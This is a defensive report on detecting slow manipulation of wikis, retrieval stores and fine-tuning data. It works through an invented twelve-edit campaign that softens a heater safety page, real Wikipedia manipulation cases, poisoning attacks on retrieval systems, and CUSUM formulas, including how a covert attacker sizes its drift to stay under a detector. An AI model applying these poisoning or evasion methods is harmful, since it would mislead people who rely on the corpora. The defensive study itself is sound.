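# Detecting slow, low-rate manipulation of continuously updated knowledge bases

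## What slow manipulation is and why single edits do not show it

A knowledge corpus is a collection of documents or records that people or language models consult and that someone keeps updating. Examples include an encyclopaedia, a company's manuals and a growing set of training examples for an AI model. Slow manipulation is the deliberate distortion of such a corpus through many changes, each of which would pass review on its own. A change is a single addition, edit or deletion, and a campaign is all the changes that one actor makes for one purpose.

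Wikipedia's volunteers have known about this problem since at least 2014, when an archived copy of the site's page on tendentious editing said that a single edit is unlikely to cause trouble, but a pattern of edits with one bias often does. Wikipedia's disruptive editing guideline lists ways that bad-faith editors avoid discipline. Some work over such a long period that "no single edit is disruptive but the overall pattern clearly is". Others edit pages that hardly anyone watches, or spread their edits over so many pages that no one person watches enough of them to notice. Language models now draw on Wikipedia too, and may repeat a page's distortions to people who never see the page.

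### Three kinds of living corpus

The most familiar continuously updated knowledge base is the public wiki, which almost anyone can edit and which keeps every earlier version of each page. Its text reaches language models mainly through snapshots, which are dated, fixed copies of the whole corpus that developers download and train on. A distortion present on the day of the snapshot goes into the training data, even if an editor removes it a week later. Wikipedia appears in nearly every major training collection, and developers usually give it more weight than ordinary web pages.

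The second kind is an organisation's document store, which holds policies, product sheets and support articles, often with text copied from public sites. Staff increasingly consult it through a retrieval system, a language model that searches the store and answers from the passages it finds. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design. A program called the retriever turns the user's question into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with the vectors of all the texts in the store. It then gives the model the question and the few texts whose vectors are closest. The model is not retrained, so an edited document can alter an answer as soon as the store has indexed the new version. If the store copies text from Wikipedia, an attacker can change what the store contains by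 editing Wikipedia.

The third kind is the fine-tuning stream, the new examples that a developer gathers and repeatedly uses to train a model further. These are typically corrected answers and conversations that users rated highly. A change in the stream affects answers by altering the model's parameters, so a user cannot trace a slanted answer to a document, and deleting the bad example does not change a model that has already been trained on it.

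*Small edits, large models* (Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, 2026) examines how much a modest number of edits can affect a language model through its training data. It studies 125 edits that a volunteer group, the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, made to 115 Wikipedia pages to add sourced material on animal welfare. The researchers paired 36 of the group's sections with 36 other sections from the same pages, then used the model's internal learning signals to estimate which sections most influenced its answers. On 80 questions about animal welfare, the group's sections took 68% of the top five places, compared with the 50% expected by chance. On 90 other questions about the same subjects, such as how many stores a supermarket has, their share was 52%, no different from chance. The researchers also trained a small model further on the group's text, after which it predicted animal-welfare text markedly better.

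This is decent evidence that edits can influence models trained on them and that the influence stays on the topic of the edits, but weaker evidence of how large the influence is. The edits made up half or all of the material in these experiments, a far higher share than in any real training collection. The researchers also measured how well models predict text, which is only an indirect indication of what a chatbot tells a user. They did not compare the group's writing with animal-welfare text by other people, so the effect may come from the subject as much as from the campaign.

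### Vandalism, bursts and slow manipulation

Suppose a wiki has a page on the safety of the Veskar 40, a fictional gas heater, and someone wants to damage or slant the page.

Open vandalism, such as replacing an article's text with an insult, is the crudest way to manipulate a knowledge base. The Signpost (2008), Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, quoted the policy of the time, which defined vandalism as a change made in a "deliberate attempt to compromise the integrity of Wikipedia". Read literally, that definition covers slow manipulation too. In practice, people use the word for damage that anyone can recognise from the edit itself, and automatic programs revert much of it before readers see it. The same article warned that users often mistake ordinary content disputes for vandalism. This confusion gets worse as edits get subtler.

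A second way is to plant a sudden burst of documents. Within a few days, a dozen new texts declare the Veskar 40 safe, all worded so that a retriever will rank them highly for questions about the heater. This is a form of poisoning, which means planting content in a corpus or training set to change a model's output. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, use the word only for attacks on training and fine-tuning, while Zhang and colleagues apply it to retrieval systems. This report uses the broad sense. In the attacks that Zhang and colleagues tested, the attacker picks questions in advance and adds several made-up texts for each. One of their examples is a system that names Tim Cook as the head of OpenAI.

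A burst is subtler than vandalism, but it leaves the honest documents in place, and they can limit its effect. Under one well-known attack, the system gave the attacker's answer to 62% of questions on a standard test set, but to only 3% once the researchers had added many more passages with the correct answer. An attacker who rewrites the correct passages removes that protection. The benchmark covers only attackers who add text, so how far redundancy helps against slow rewriting is an open question.

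Slow manipulation of the heater page would consist of small edits to the existing text, made weeks apart, perhaps from several accounts. Wikipedia calls accounts sockpuppets when the same person or team runs them while posing as independent people. Its sockpuppetry policy allows second accounts for privacy, security and testing, but forbids using them to escape scrutiny, because an editor who splits their edit history across undisclosed accounts may prevent others from seeing the pattern in it.

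### Twelve edits to a safety page

Here is the invented page at the start and at the end of a year in which it received one edit a month.

| First version, 1 January | Last version, 31 December |
|---|---|
| The Veskar 40 is a portable gas heater. | The Veskar 40 is a portable gas heater. |
| In closed rooms it gives off dangerous amounts of carbon monoxide. | In poorly ventilated rooms it gives off raised amounts of carbon monoxide. |
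| A national testing laboratory measured 180 parts per million after one hour and advised against all indoor use. | The maker advises users to open a window. |
| Doctors have traced 14 poisonings to the heater, two of them fatal. | Doctors have reported several incidents involving the heater. |
| The maker first denied the fault, then recalled 60,000 heaters in 2021. | The maker voluntarily recalled 60,000 heaters in 2021. |
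| Later units have an automatic shut-off, which failed in 3 of 20 laboratory tests. | Later units have an automatic shut-off. |

If a person asked a retrieval system whether the heater is safe indoors, it would probably answer "no" from the January text and "yes, with a window open" from the December text. These are the steps between the two versions.

| Month | Change | Why a reviewer accepts it |
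|---|---|---|
| January | "Dangerous amounts" becomes "raised amounts" | The wording is more neutral, and the measured figure follows in the next sentence |
| February | "Closed rooms" becomes "poorly ventilated rooms" | The manual has this phrase |
| March | A trade magazine's article replaces the laboratory's report as the source | The link to the report is dead |
| April | The figure of 180 parts per million goes | The magazine article does not contain it |
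| May | A sentence on opening a window comes in | It is true, useful and sourced to the manual |
| June | The laboratory's advice against indoor use goes | It predates the recall and clashes with the newer advice |
| July | "Traced 14 poisonings to" becomes "reported 14 poisonings involving" | No inquiry has settled the cause |
| August | "Two of them fatal" goes | The only source is a local newspaper, and a claim about deaths needs a better one |
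| September | "14 poisonings" becomes "several incidents" | The count is years old |
| October | The maker's first denial goes | It is too much detail for a short page |
| November | "Recalled" becomes "voluntarily recalled" | No regulator ordered the recall |
| December | The failed tests of the shut-off go | Twenty tests are few, and no working source on the page supports them |

Every sentence in the December version is true. The manipulation closely resembles a "clean label" attack on training data, which Fendley and colleagues define as one where a human checker would judge each altered example to be correctly labelled. Such attacks are generally harder to detect than those that mislabel examples. Five of the twelve edits to the heater page only delete something, but Fendley and colleagues found that nearly all published work on poisoning concerns inserted or substituted text.

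The edits also depend on one another. The softer adjective introduced in January was harmless because a specific number followed it, but the April edit deleted that number. The deletion was correct only because the March edit had replaced the source, and the June edit removed a contradiction that the May edit had created. A reviewer compares each new version with the one just before it, so each accepted edit becomes part of the standard for the next review, and by December that standard has changed.

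A very careful reviewer could have stopped the sequence in March by repairing the dead link with an archived copy of the laboratory's report, which would have removed the justification for April's edit. But that takes perhaps half an hour for a change that looks like housekeeping, and ordinary procedure does not require it. Wikipedia's disruptive editing guideline first recommends assuming good faith and reverting unsourced material, and it advises doing nothing if the editor then comes back with a source. The guideline covers only gross and repeated violations, not subtle questions on which reasonable people may disagree, and all twelve edits raise subtle questions of that sort.

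### Honest drift and deliberate drift

The difference between the January and December versions does not prove that someone manipulated the page. If the maker had replaced the burner after the recall and later tests had found the new heaters safe, twelve unconnected volunteers might have produced the same text by updating the page as the news came in, and the January version would then have been the misleading one.

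People who work with data streams call the general phenomenon concept drift, which is a change over time in the distribution of data. The change can be in what kinds of items arrive, or in how their features relate to what a model is meant to predict. Drift is usually classified by its shape. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) distinguishes sudden drift, where a new pattern replaces the old one at a single moment (because of a pandemic, a new regulation, or a broken machine), from gradual drift, where the new pattern slowly becomes the more common one. In incremental drift, the data pass through intermediate stages, and a stage may differ too little from its neighbours to be statistically significant. In recurrent drift, an old pattern returns.

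Slow manipulation most resembles the incremental kind. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, write the state of a stream during such a drift as

(1 − α) · D₀ + α · D₁, with α = (j − t₁) / (t₂ − t₁),

where D₀ is the old distribution, D₁ the new one, and α climbs from 0 to 1 as the item number j runs from the start of the drift, t₁, to its end, t₂. As a rough picture of the heater page, twelve equal steps raise α by a twelfth each, so a comparison of neighbouring versions catches about 8% of the movement at a time. The formula contains no term for motive. Neither do the four shapes: *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (2025) gives, as its example of ordinary gradual drift, fraudsters who adapt their techniques over months.

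Korycki and Krawczyk explain that automatic detectors look for drift in batches because a detector that reacted to single items would react to every bit of noise. Existing detectors measure how much a new batch differs from an old one but ignore what the items contain, so they cannot tell real drift from drift that an attacker has staged. Korycki and Krawczyk suggest that real drift should take up more and more of a stream, while an attack will usually come in episodes and remain a small part of it. This is plausible for the streams of labelled examples they studied, but it applies poorly to a wiki or a document store, where accepted edits stay in place and distortion accumulates just as honest revision does.

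When attackers try to evade a classifier, such as a spam filter, the drift they cause depends on the defence, according to *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018). The attacker first learns how the deployed model behaves, then adapts to evade it. A patient editor likewise learns which edits reviewers let through. The paper adds that the drift detector can itself become a target.

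The direction of the twelve edits, which all favour the maker, looks like better evidence than their amount, but it would still produce false alarms in a large corpus. If honest edits were equally likely to soften or harden a page, twelve softening edits in a row would have a probability of 1 in 4,096. A corpus of 100,000 honest pages, each edited twelve times, would therefore contain about 24 such runs by chance, and each would set off a false alarm. The true number would be higher because honest edits are not independent of one another. A successful recall, for example, pushes every honest editor in the same direction.

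Even knowing an editor's purpose may not show whether the edits distort a page. The Pro-Animal Wikipedians deliberately chose their topic and wanted to make it more prominent, but Brazilek and colleagues describe their edits as factual and within Wikipedia's rules. Wikipedia defines neutrality as giving each view the space that reliable sources give it, so whether such edits distort a page depends on whether the page still does this. Judging that requires looking at the whole page, or a whole group of pages, and knowing something about the world outside them.

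So the evidence has to come from several places, and much of it is lost unless someone has arranged in advance to keep it. The tasks, in working order, are these:

1. Learn from known campaigns what manipulators do and what gave them away.
2. Decide how long a manipulation may run before an alarm, and how many false alarms are tolerable.
3. Keep a record of every change that an auditor can trust.
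4. Screen changes on arrival and hold back the doubtful ones.
5. Link accounts and sources that act together.
6. Measure how whole topics move over many changes.
7. Put the same questions to a retrieval system after each update.
8. Check the fine-tuning stream and the models trained on it.
9. Investigate alarms and repair the corpus.
10. Plant harmless test changes to find out whether the monitoring works.

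## What known campaigns did and how they were found

Wikipedia is a good place to study manipulation because it publishes every edit and investigates suspicious accounts publicly. Journalists and researchers have described four campaigns, on Wikipedia or on imitations of it, in enough detail to compare them. A contractor allegedly edited pages for clients of a London public relations firm. A set of sockpuppets rewrote pages about candidates in an American election, a group of administrators controlled the whole Croatian edition for years, and a Russian agency planned its own reference sites. Only the contractor's work closely resembles the twelve edits to the heater page. The other campaigns were faster, more open or mostly still plans, but they show what tends to expose a campaign.

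### Portland Communications and its contractor

Portland Communications is a London public relations firm that has worked for the state of Qatar. In January 2026, The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *London PR firm rewrites Wikipedia for governments and billionaires* reported that Portland had hired middlemen to obscure unwelcome facts on its clients' Wikipedia pages. A later Bureau newsletter, *To put it simply, it's hard to publish misinformation on Wikipedia*, reported that the other beneficiaries included a factional government in Libya and a struggling billion-dollar philanthropy project. Wikipedia's terms of use forbid undisclosed paid editing.

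The Bureau dates the edits to between 2016 and 2024. The Jerusalem Post's account of the investigation attributes the edits up to 2021 to a separate firm, Web3 Consulting. It also mentions an older allegation that in 2012 Portland worked to get an offensive nickname for the beer Stella Artois off Wikipedia on behalf of the brewer. Portland had been caught editing before, and the Bureau gives this as the firm's reason for using a contractor, whose accounts would carry no trace of Portland.

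On the pages about Qatar, the edits added qualifications to critical reporting or moved it below more flattering material. They also obscured mentions of a large terrorist-financing case involving Qatari businessmen. A reviewer who checks only for deleted text will miss criticism that was moved further down a page. *PR firm linked to Gates-backed AGRA edited Wikipedia to remove criticism*, by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know, describes how the consultants deleted criticism and independent evaluations of performance from the page of AGRA, the philanthropy project.

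Alberto Fittarelli, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, told the Bureau that professional manipulators know that "small, incremental changes are likely to stick for longer". This is an expert's judgement rather than a measurement, though it fits what reviewers can and cannot see. Testing it would require comparing how long large and small edits with the same slant survive on similar pages.

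Wikipedia banned a network of 26 sockpuppets on suspicion of paid editing, which stopped the accounts but did not establish who was paying. The link to Portland came from six former employees who had been involved in some of the work and who talked to the Bureau's reporter, Claire Wilmot, after months of persuasion. Wilmot then compared what they said with Wikipedia's edit histories. She told Mantzarlis (2026), in *How to investigate potential sockpuppets and manipulation on Wikipedia*, that the public records gave her a "huge body of evidence that could corroborate what my sources were saying". She needed both sources, because the records alone would have shown accounts acting together for an unknown purpose, and the employees' stories alone would have been hard to check.

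Portland did not answer the Bureau's questions, but a spokesperson told The Guardian that Portland "does not have a relationship with the firm mentioned" and strictly follows the guidelines of all social media platforms. This statement is in the present tense and leaves open whether a relationship existed in the years at issue, though The Jerusalem Post reports it as a denial. There is no evidence that Portland's founder, Tim Allan, took part. He sold most of his shares in 2012 and left in 2019.

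People also disagree about what the case shows about Wikipedia. In March 2026 Elon Musk endorsed a post on X that cited the investigation as proof of a site "corrupt to its core". The Bureau called this a complete distortion, since its story had described how hard it is to make paid edits and keep them in place. The ban on the 26 accounts and Wikipedia's reversal of the AGRA edits once the violations came to light both support the Bureau's view. Still, Wikipedia's defences made the alleged work laborious without stopping it, and it went on for eight years.

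### The 4hgoat accounts before the 2026 midterms

On 21 September 2026, six weeks before the US midterm elections, an account named 4hgoat rewrote the "Political positions" section of the Wikipedia page on Amish Shah, the Democratic candidate in Arizona's 1st congressional district. Wikipedia's administrators have since blocked 4hgoat and 12 other accounts as sockpuppets, according to *Sockpuppets rewrote Wikipedia to present Democratic candidates as socialists* (Mantzarlis, 2026). Nine of the 13 accounts made 163 edits to pages connected with competitive races in the ten weeks before the vote. Most of these edits were attempts to alter the pages of candidates in five Republican-held districts that the Democrats hoped to win.

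The first rewrite removed a description of Shah as a "moderate Democrat" with a reputation for working with the other party. It added that he had appeared at a 2019 health care panel organised by the Democratic Socialists of America and had supported Medicare for All, a plan for public health insurance. A week later the account added that Shah "has been described by his opponents as a socialist". This was accurate, since his opponent had said much the same in a speech on 10 September. As on the heater page, an editor can distort a page by choosing which true statements to include.

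The same edit added that Shah had voted for Donald Trump in the 2016 Republican primary. This could put off Democratic voters, but it doesn't make him look like a socialist. If a program scored each edit as moving the page to the left or right, the two additions might therefore have cancelled out. Both could lose him votes, but a program would detect that only if it were set up to measure how favourable the page was to the candidate.

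The new text stayed up in some form for two and a half weeks, until an administrator restored the earlier wording on 8 October. People opened the page about 10,800 times in that period, or roughly 600 times a day. This is an upper limit on how many people saw the rewrite, because some visitors will not have read that section or will have come more than once.

Administrators connected the accounts through technical data and behaviour. Some accounts shared devices and locations. Others tried to restore text minutes or hours after an administrator had blocked an earlier account for adding it. The technical evidence is stronger, because an unconnected person who liked the deleted text might also restore it, though they would be very unlikely to do so repeatedly within minutes. A team that waited three weeks before each restoration and used a new device each time would have given the administrators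 neither clue.

The evidence linking the accounts to one another does not identify the people behind them. The edits closely matched the Republican campaign's message. The party's congressional committee had called Shah's health plan a "socialist government takeover" and circulated video of the 2019 panel. Because the message was public, any supporter could have copied it. The match may show where the editors got their material, but it is poor evidence of who directed them.

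### The capture of Croatian Wikipedia

Each language edition of Wikipedia chooses its own administrators, the volunteers who can block users and delete pages, and writes most of its own rules. From at least 2011 until 2020, a small group of administrators controlled the Croatian edition and filled it with far-right bias and disinformation. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2023) reconstructs how this happened from 15 interviews with editors of the Croatian and Serbian editions and people who work across all editions. The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, also published an outside expert's assessment in June 2021. The group seems to have consisted of "real-life friends, ideological sympathisers, and political allies", according to the assessment, as quoted in The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical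 right agendas*.

The best-known example of their work is the page on Jasenovac, a concentration camp that Croatia's fascist Ustasha regime ran during the Second World War. The English, German, French and Spanish editions called it a concentration and extermination camp. Between 2017 and 2020 the Croatian page called it a "collection and labor camp" and gave known deniers' low death tolls the same weight as professional historians' figures. Other pages played down the convictions of Croatians for war crimes in the 1990s.

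The group needed little stealth because it controlled the review. According to Kharazian and colleagues, the edition's founders had drifted away between 2005 and 2007, and a second generation of administrators took over. For a time, their leader was almost the only active "bureaucrat", the rank that can appoint and remove administrators. A second prominent member set up private chat channels and installed friendly administrators and two checkusers. Checkusers can see the technical data behind accounts, such as internet addresses, and use it to find sockpuppets. One checkuser later fabricated such data to try to prove his own innocence. The group also used sockpuppets to rig administrator elections, blocked critics, and repeatedly deleted edits on gay and transgender subjects over small points of language or style.

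*Croatian Wikipedia*, an article in The Signpost (Smallbones, 2021), says that editors had complained about the edition since about 2007 and that the press had reported on the problem since 2010. In 2018 the news site Balkan Insight described how the edition had made a concentration camp "disappear", and cited Croatian historians who considered it unreliable. But the process through which Wikipedians discuss problems across editions failed to settle the matter for years. In November 2020, about thirteen years after the first complaints, Wikipedians finally used such a discussion to ban the leading administrator, who had a large set of sockpuppets, from every edition. Better detection would have shortened the delay very little, because nobody outside the group had both the power and the will to act.

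Why Croatian Wikipedia fell and Serbian Wikipedia did not is still a matter of argument. The assessment put part of the blame on the decision in 2003 to split the Serbo-Croatian edition along national lines, which sorted editors by political outlook. It recommended that the communities consider reuniting. Kharazian and colleagues object that the Serbian and Bosnian editions came out of the same split without suffering the same fate. They propose three conditions that together opened the way to capture:

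- The edition was worth capturing, because it had a large audience and national stories mattered to its readers.
- Newcomers could not easily rise to positions of power. A founder of Serbian Wikipedia, by contrast, recalled offering administrator rights to anyone who stayed and edited for a month.
- Personal ties did the work of written rules. In June 2021 the Croatian page on administrators still had no procedure for removing one, while the Serbian edition had such a procedure and let only established accounts vote.

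The comparison is persuasive about how the group kept control but is weaker evidence of what caused the capture. It covers two editions that differ in several ways at once, and the interviewees, speaking in 2022, were explaining an outcome they already knew. The Serbian edition was also bigger, averaging 318 active editors a month since 2016 against 181 on the Croatian one, although the group's hostility helped keep the Croatian number down. The Serbian edition escaped capture, but it still showed bias. Earlier research cited by Kharazian and colleagues found that a version of its page on the Srebrenica massacre had played down the killings.

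Editors also dispute who deserves credit for the rescue. The Record's article says the Foundation banned the administrator after its investigation, but Smallbones says the volunteers' ban came first and the expert only started work in February 2021. In a comment under the article, Smallbones gave the volunteers all the credit. Jan Eissfeldt, the Foundation's head of trust and safety, conceded that it "did not adequately understand some of the unique risks", particularly those of running separate editions for closely related languages in one family.

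### The Social Design Agency's plans

The three campaigns described above worked inside Wikipedia, but the Social Design Agency planned to bypass it. The agency is a private Moscow company under American, British and EU sanctions for spreading disinformation at the Kremlin's direction. In *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show*, Baker and Bengani (2026) examined 73 leaked files for Bloomberg News, dated May 2023 to April 2026. The files describe a network of reference sites, news outlets and fake think tanks meant to shape the answers of search engines and AI chatbots.

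In a proposal for Armenia dated 14 April 2026, the agency planned to clone Wikipedia, optimise the copy for search engines, track which pages drew the most readers and insert its own material into them. One page would falsely accuse a leading politician of crimes. The agency promised 5,000 visitors a day within three months, although Armenia was to vote on 7 June, less than eight weeks after the proposal's date.

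A more ambitious planning document for Germany, dated 15 January, states that the agency had created 200,000 web pages and sets monthly targets of 100 edited articles and six "trained" AI platforms. "Trained" is used loosely here, since an outsider cannot train another company's chatbot and can only supply text that the company may collect or the chatbot may find. At that rate, the editors would reach 0.6% of the pages in a year. If the rest were faithful copies of Wikipedia, they would make the clone look credible, and someone who checked a few pages at random would probably find nothing wrong.

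Bloomberg's reporters checked historical records of the domain name system, which translates web addresses into the numerical addresses of servers, and confirmed that 42 websites shown in the leaked screenshots had existed. Nearly all had used the same Russian server address, which also appears in the files. The reporters separately found three Wikipedia-style sites for Armenia, created in January, which their hosting company had recently suspended.

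This is good evidence that the agency, or someone working with it, built websites, but there is no evidence that the websites worked. The figure of 200,000 pages comes from the agency's own planning document, which does not name the sites, and the agency runs on performance targets and has every reason to impress its customers. Baker and Bengani do not report any chatbot repeating a claim from one of the sites. The Armenian prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, won the June election decisively despite Russian attempts to discredit him, but many things affect an election, so his win is weak evidence about whether the sites had any effect. Euromaidan Press' *Russia is manipulating global AI chatbot ecosystems with fabricated websites* presents the manipulation as fact in its headline, but it relies on the same Bloomberg story.

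The files are probably genuine. Most do not carry the agency's logo, and the agency did not reply to Bloomberg. European officials and researchers judged them genuine based on their content and their resemblance to agency documents that came out in 2024. A forger could have imitated those documents, so the server records are stronger evidence than the resemblance.

Ruwiki, an openly Russian project that started in 2023 as a copy of Wikipedia, has already edited what it copied. It describes the 2022 massacre at Bucha in Ukraine as a "provocation" and has dropped material about the recruitment of Russian prisoners for the war. Readers can see who runs Ruwiki, but the agency apparently meant to hide the origin of its sites. A site's owner, unlike an editor of Wikipedia, can also hide the history of its pages.

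### The traces they left

The table sets out what each campaign left behind. For the Social Design Agency, some entries describe plans.

| Campaign | Accounts or sites | Timing | Sources | Direction of wording | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portland's alleged contractor | 26 sockpuppets | 2016 to 2024 | Independent evaluations removed from AGRA's page | Criticism softened, buried or deleted, to the clients' benefit | A ban for suspected paid editing, then former employees whose stories matched the edit history |
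| 4hgoat | 13 sockpuppets, some on shared devices | Ten weeks before an election; deleted text back within minutes or hours of a block | A panel appearance and opponents' descriptions brought in | Against Democratic candidates | Shared devices and locations, and the repeated restorations |
| Croatian Wikipedia | Allied administrators, checkusers and sockpuppets | About ten years | Deniers' figures given equal weight with historians' | Milder terms for Ustasha crimes | Editors' complaints, press reports and the contrast with other editions |
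| Social Design Agency | 42 sites, nearly all at one server address | Armenian clones created five months before an election | Text copied from Wikipedia; pages meant to support one another | Favourable to Russia (planned) | Leaked files, supported by server records |

In every case the wording shifted in a consistent direction, but nobody found a campaign by measuring that shift. The closest anyone came was comparing the Jasenovac page with other language editions, which people did by reading them. People discovered the other three campaigns through accounts, servers and insiders who talked, then used the wording to help establish what each campaign was for. This may reflect which tools people had more than which work best, because Wikipedia has long had a procedure for matching accounts but has none for tracking the slant of a topic.

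Investigators also depended on records that others had kept. Wilmot needed old versions of pages, and Bloomberg's reporters needed old server data. Such records can be unreliable. In the Croatian case, a member of the campaign was in charge of the evidence and falsified it.

A larger problem with learning from these cases is that they include only the campaigns somebody caught. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 careless and 100 careful campaigns are under way, and investigators find 60 of the careless ones but only 5 of the careful ones. Careless campaigns would then make up 92% of the 65 known campaigns but only half of all campaigns. A detector built from the known cases would look for shared devices and hasty restorations. It would do well when tested on those cases but miss nearly all campaigns without those signs.

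The bias also affects durations. The Portland edits allegedly went on for eight years before they became public, but a campaign that began in the same month and is still running undetected would appear in no list, so the average length of known campaigns probably understates how long the successful ones last. According to Mantzarlis's guide to such investigations, Wikipedia has identified almost 28,000 people who ran two or more accounts deceptively, but nobody knows what share of the real number that is. Cases are even harder to count when people disagree over whether a campaign exists at all, as in those about Israel and Palestine.

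Leaks correct the bias a little, because a former employee may talk however subtle the edits were. The Portland case therefore probably gives a more accurate picture of careful work than the 4hgoat case does. But leaks over-represent large operations with staff, contractors and paperwork. A patient person working alone from a single account has no colleagues to talk to reporters and no second device to match.

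## How long a slow change can go undetected

Known campaigns are a biased guide to how quickly a defender could catch one, but the statistics of change detection offers another. Its models assume a stream of noisy measurements that someone begins to push in one direction at an unknown moment, and they give the time a test needs to detect the change. An organisation can calculate this before it chooses any tools, to learn whether its detection target is possible.

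A more sensitive test shortens the detection delay, which is the time from the start of a manipulation to the alarm. It also shortens the false-alarm interval, which is the average time between alarms when nothing is wrong. Setting the target therefore means trading faster detection against more frequent false alarms. The delay multiplied by the rate of manipulation gives the accumulated damage, or how far the manipulator has moved the corpus before the alarm.

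An organisation that watches 1,000 topics separately will get about two false alarms a week, even if each topic averages only one every ten years (3,650 days). Any one topic also has about a 10% chance of a false alarm in its first year, because the waiting time for a false alarm roughly follows an exponential distribution (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021, *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*).

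### The cumulative-sum test

Factories have long used a simple monitor called a Shewhart chart, which compares each new measurement with a fixed limit and ignores earlier ones. A reviewer who judges each edit alone does much the same. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up evidence across measurements. Xie and colleagues note that its advantage over the Shewhart chart is greatest when the change is small.

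Suppose that each day yields one number for how far that day's edits moved a topic in the suspected direction (choosing that number is a problem of its own). On honest days it averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1. Once the manipulation starts, the average rises to m and stays there, so the topic moves an extra m every day. The test then has four steps:

1. Score the day's number, x, as m · (x − m/2). This is the logarithm of how much more probable x is under manipulation than on an honest day.
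2. Add the score to a running total.
3. If the total is below zero, reset it to zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the total reaches a threshold, h.

On average, the total falls on days without manipulation and rises on days with it. If the total were never reset, a long period without manipulation would push it far below zero, and a manipulator could then work for months before it climbed back up.

Here is the test on ten invented measurements, with m = 1 and h = 3. The manipulation begins on day 5.

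| Day | Measurement | Score | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.8 | −1.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | −0.4 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.6 |
| 7 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| 9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 3.7 (alarm) |

No single measurement reaches 2, so a fixed limit of two standard deviations would have missed the manipulation. The total was last at zero on day 4, which is a good estimate of when the manipulation started. However, a threshold of 3 would cause several false alarms a year, which is too many for most real uses.

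*Sequential change-point detection* (2022) points out that the test needs no past data except the previous total, so it is practical to run on thousands of topics. However, an investigator must look elsewhere to find out which edits raised the total.

Xie and colleagues demonstrate the test on a harder case, a shift of 0.1 standard deviations after 500 observations, which is too small to see in a plot of the data. With a threshold of 2, the alarm came 60 observations after the shift. A threshold of 1 would have detected the shift sooner, but it would also have caused a false alarm at observation 112. The 60-observation delay was lucky, since the formulas below give an average delay of about 230 observations for a threshold of 2.

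### What a ten-year false-alarm interval costs

For a steady drift of size m in noise with a standard deviation of 1, the averages have exact formulas, which Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, take from earlier work:

false-alarm interval = (2/m²)(eʰ − h − 1)

detection delay = (2/m²)(e⁻ʰ + h − 1)

For a drift of 0.1 a day and a false-alarm interval of 3,650 days, 2/m² is 200. That means eʰ − h − 1 must equal 18.25, which gives a threshold of about 3.11. The second formula then gives an average wait of 200 × (0.045 + 2.107), or about 430 days. The table repeats the calculation for two other drift rates and adds the average wait under a fixed limit applied to each day separately, with the same false-alarm interval.

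| Drift per day | Threshold h | CUSUM delay in days | Accumulated damage | Delay with a fixed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.51 | 13 | 13 | about 140 |
| 0.1 | 3.11 | 430 | 43 | about 2,500 |
| 0.01 | 0.55 | 2,530 | 25 | about 3,500 |

The middle rate does the most damage. A manipulator who pushes hard has less than two weeks before detection, while one who pushes very gently has nearly seven years but moves the topic only slightly each day. Across all possible rates, the damage peaks at about 46, when a drift of 0.055 a day runs for some 850 days.

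In the bottom row, the test barely detects the manipulation. Without any manipulation, an alarm would come after 3,650 days on average, so one after 2,530 days is weak evidence of manipulation, and staff would have good reason to dismiss it. If nothing pulled the topic back, random variation in honest edits would typically move it by about 50 in either direction over 2,530 days, twice as far as the manipulator did.

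A more sophisticated test would not shorten the delay much, because CUSUM has the shortest worst-case average delay of any test with the same false-alarm interval, given the same assumptions. If a supplier promises to detect a drift of 0.1 within a month at this false-alarm interval, its product must either measure something less noisy or use information that the model leaves out.

The heater page shows how demanding this is for a single page. If staff can handle one false alarm a day across a corpus of 100,000 pages, each page must average 100,000 days between false alarms. At one edit a month, that is about 3,300 edits. Even if every slanted edit moved the page by a full standard deviation, CUSUM would need about 13 edits on average to raise an alarm, while the campaign needed only 12.

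### An attacker who knows the false-alarm interval

Textbook results assume that the size of the drift is fixed. Ramtin and colleagues show that, under this assumption, the detection delay grows only with the logarithm of the time between false alarms, which favors defenders. For a drift of 1 a day, lengthening that time from one year to ten raises the delay from 8.5 days to 13.

But a manipulator who knows the interval can choose a drift to suit it. Ramtin and colleagues call an attacker covert if the delay grows in proportion to the interval, and they prove that this happens when the drift shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the interval. If the drift is exactly one divided by that square root, the delay is always 56% of the interval. With an interval of 3,650 days, the drift is about 0.017 a day, the delay is about 2,050 days and the damage is 34. If the drift shrinks faster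 still, the delay approaches the whole interval, and the alarm comes no sooner than a false one would.

The greatest damage an attacker can do grows with the square root of the interval. The formulas give these worst cases:

| False-alarm interval | Most damaging drift per day | Delay | Accumulated damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.60 | 7 days | 4 |
| 365 days | 0.17 | 85 days | 15 |
| 3,650 days | 0.055 | 850 days | 46 |

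A defender can also start with the damage the organisation can bear and use the table to find the corresponding interval between false alarms. Limiting damage to 10, for instance, requires an interval of about 170 days per topic, or about six false alarms a day across 1,000 topics.

These results assume continuous observation, but edits and daily measurements come one at a time. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026) extend the results to separate observations in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*. No exact formulas exist for that case, but the researchers prove that the continuous formulas become accurate as the drift gets smaller, for measurements with a normal or an exponential distribution. The table rows for slow drifts are therefore more reliable than the row for a drift of 1 a day.

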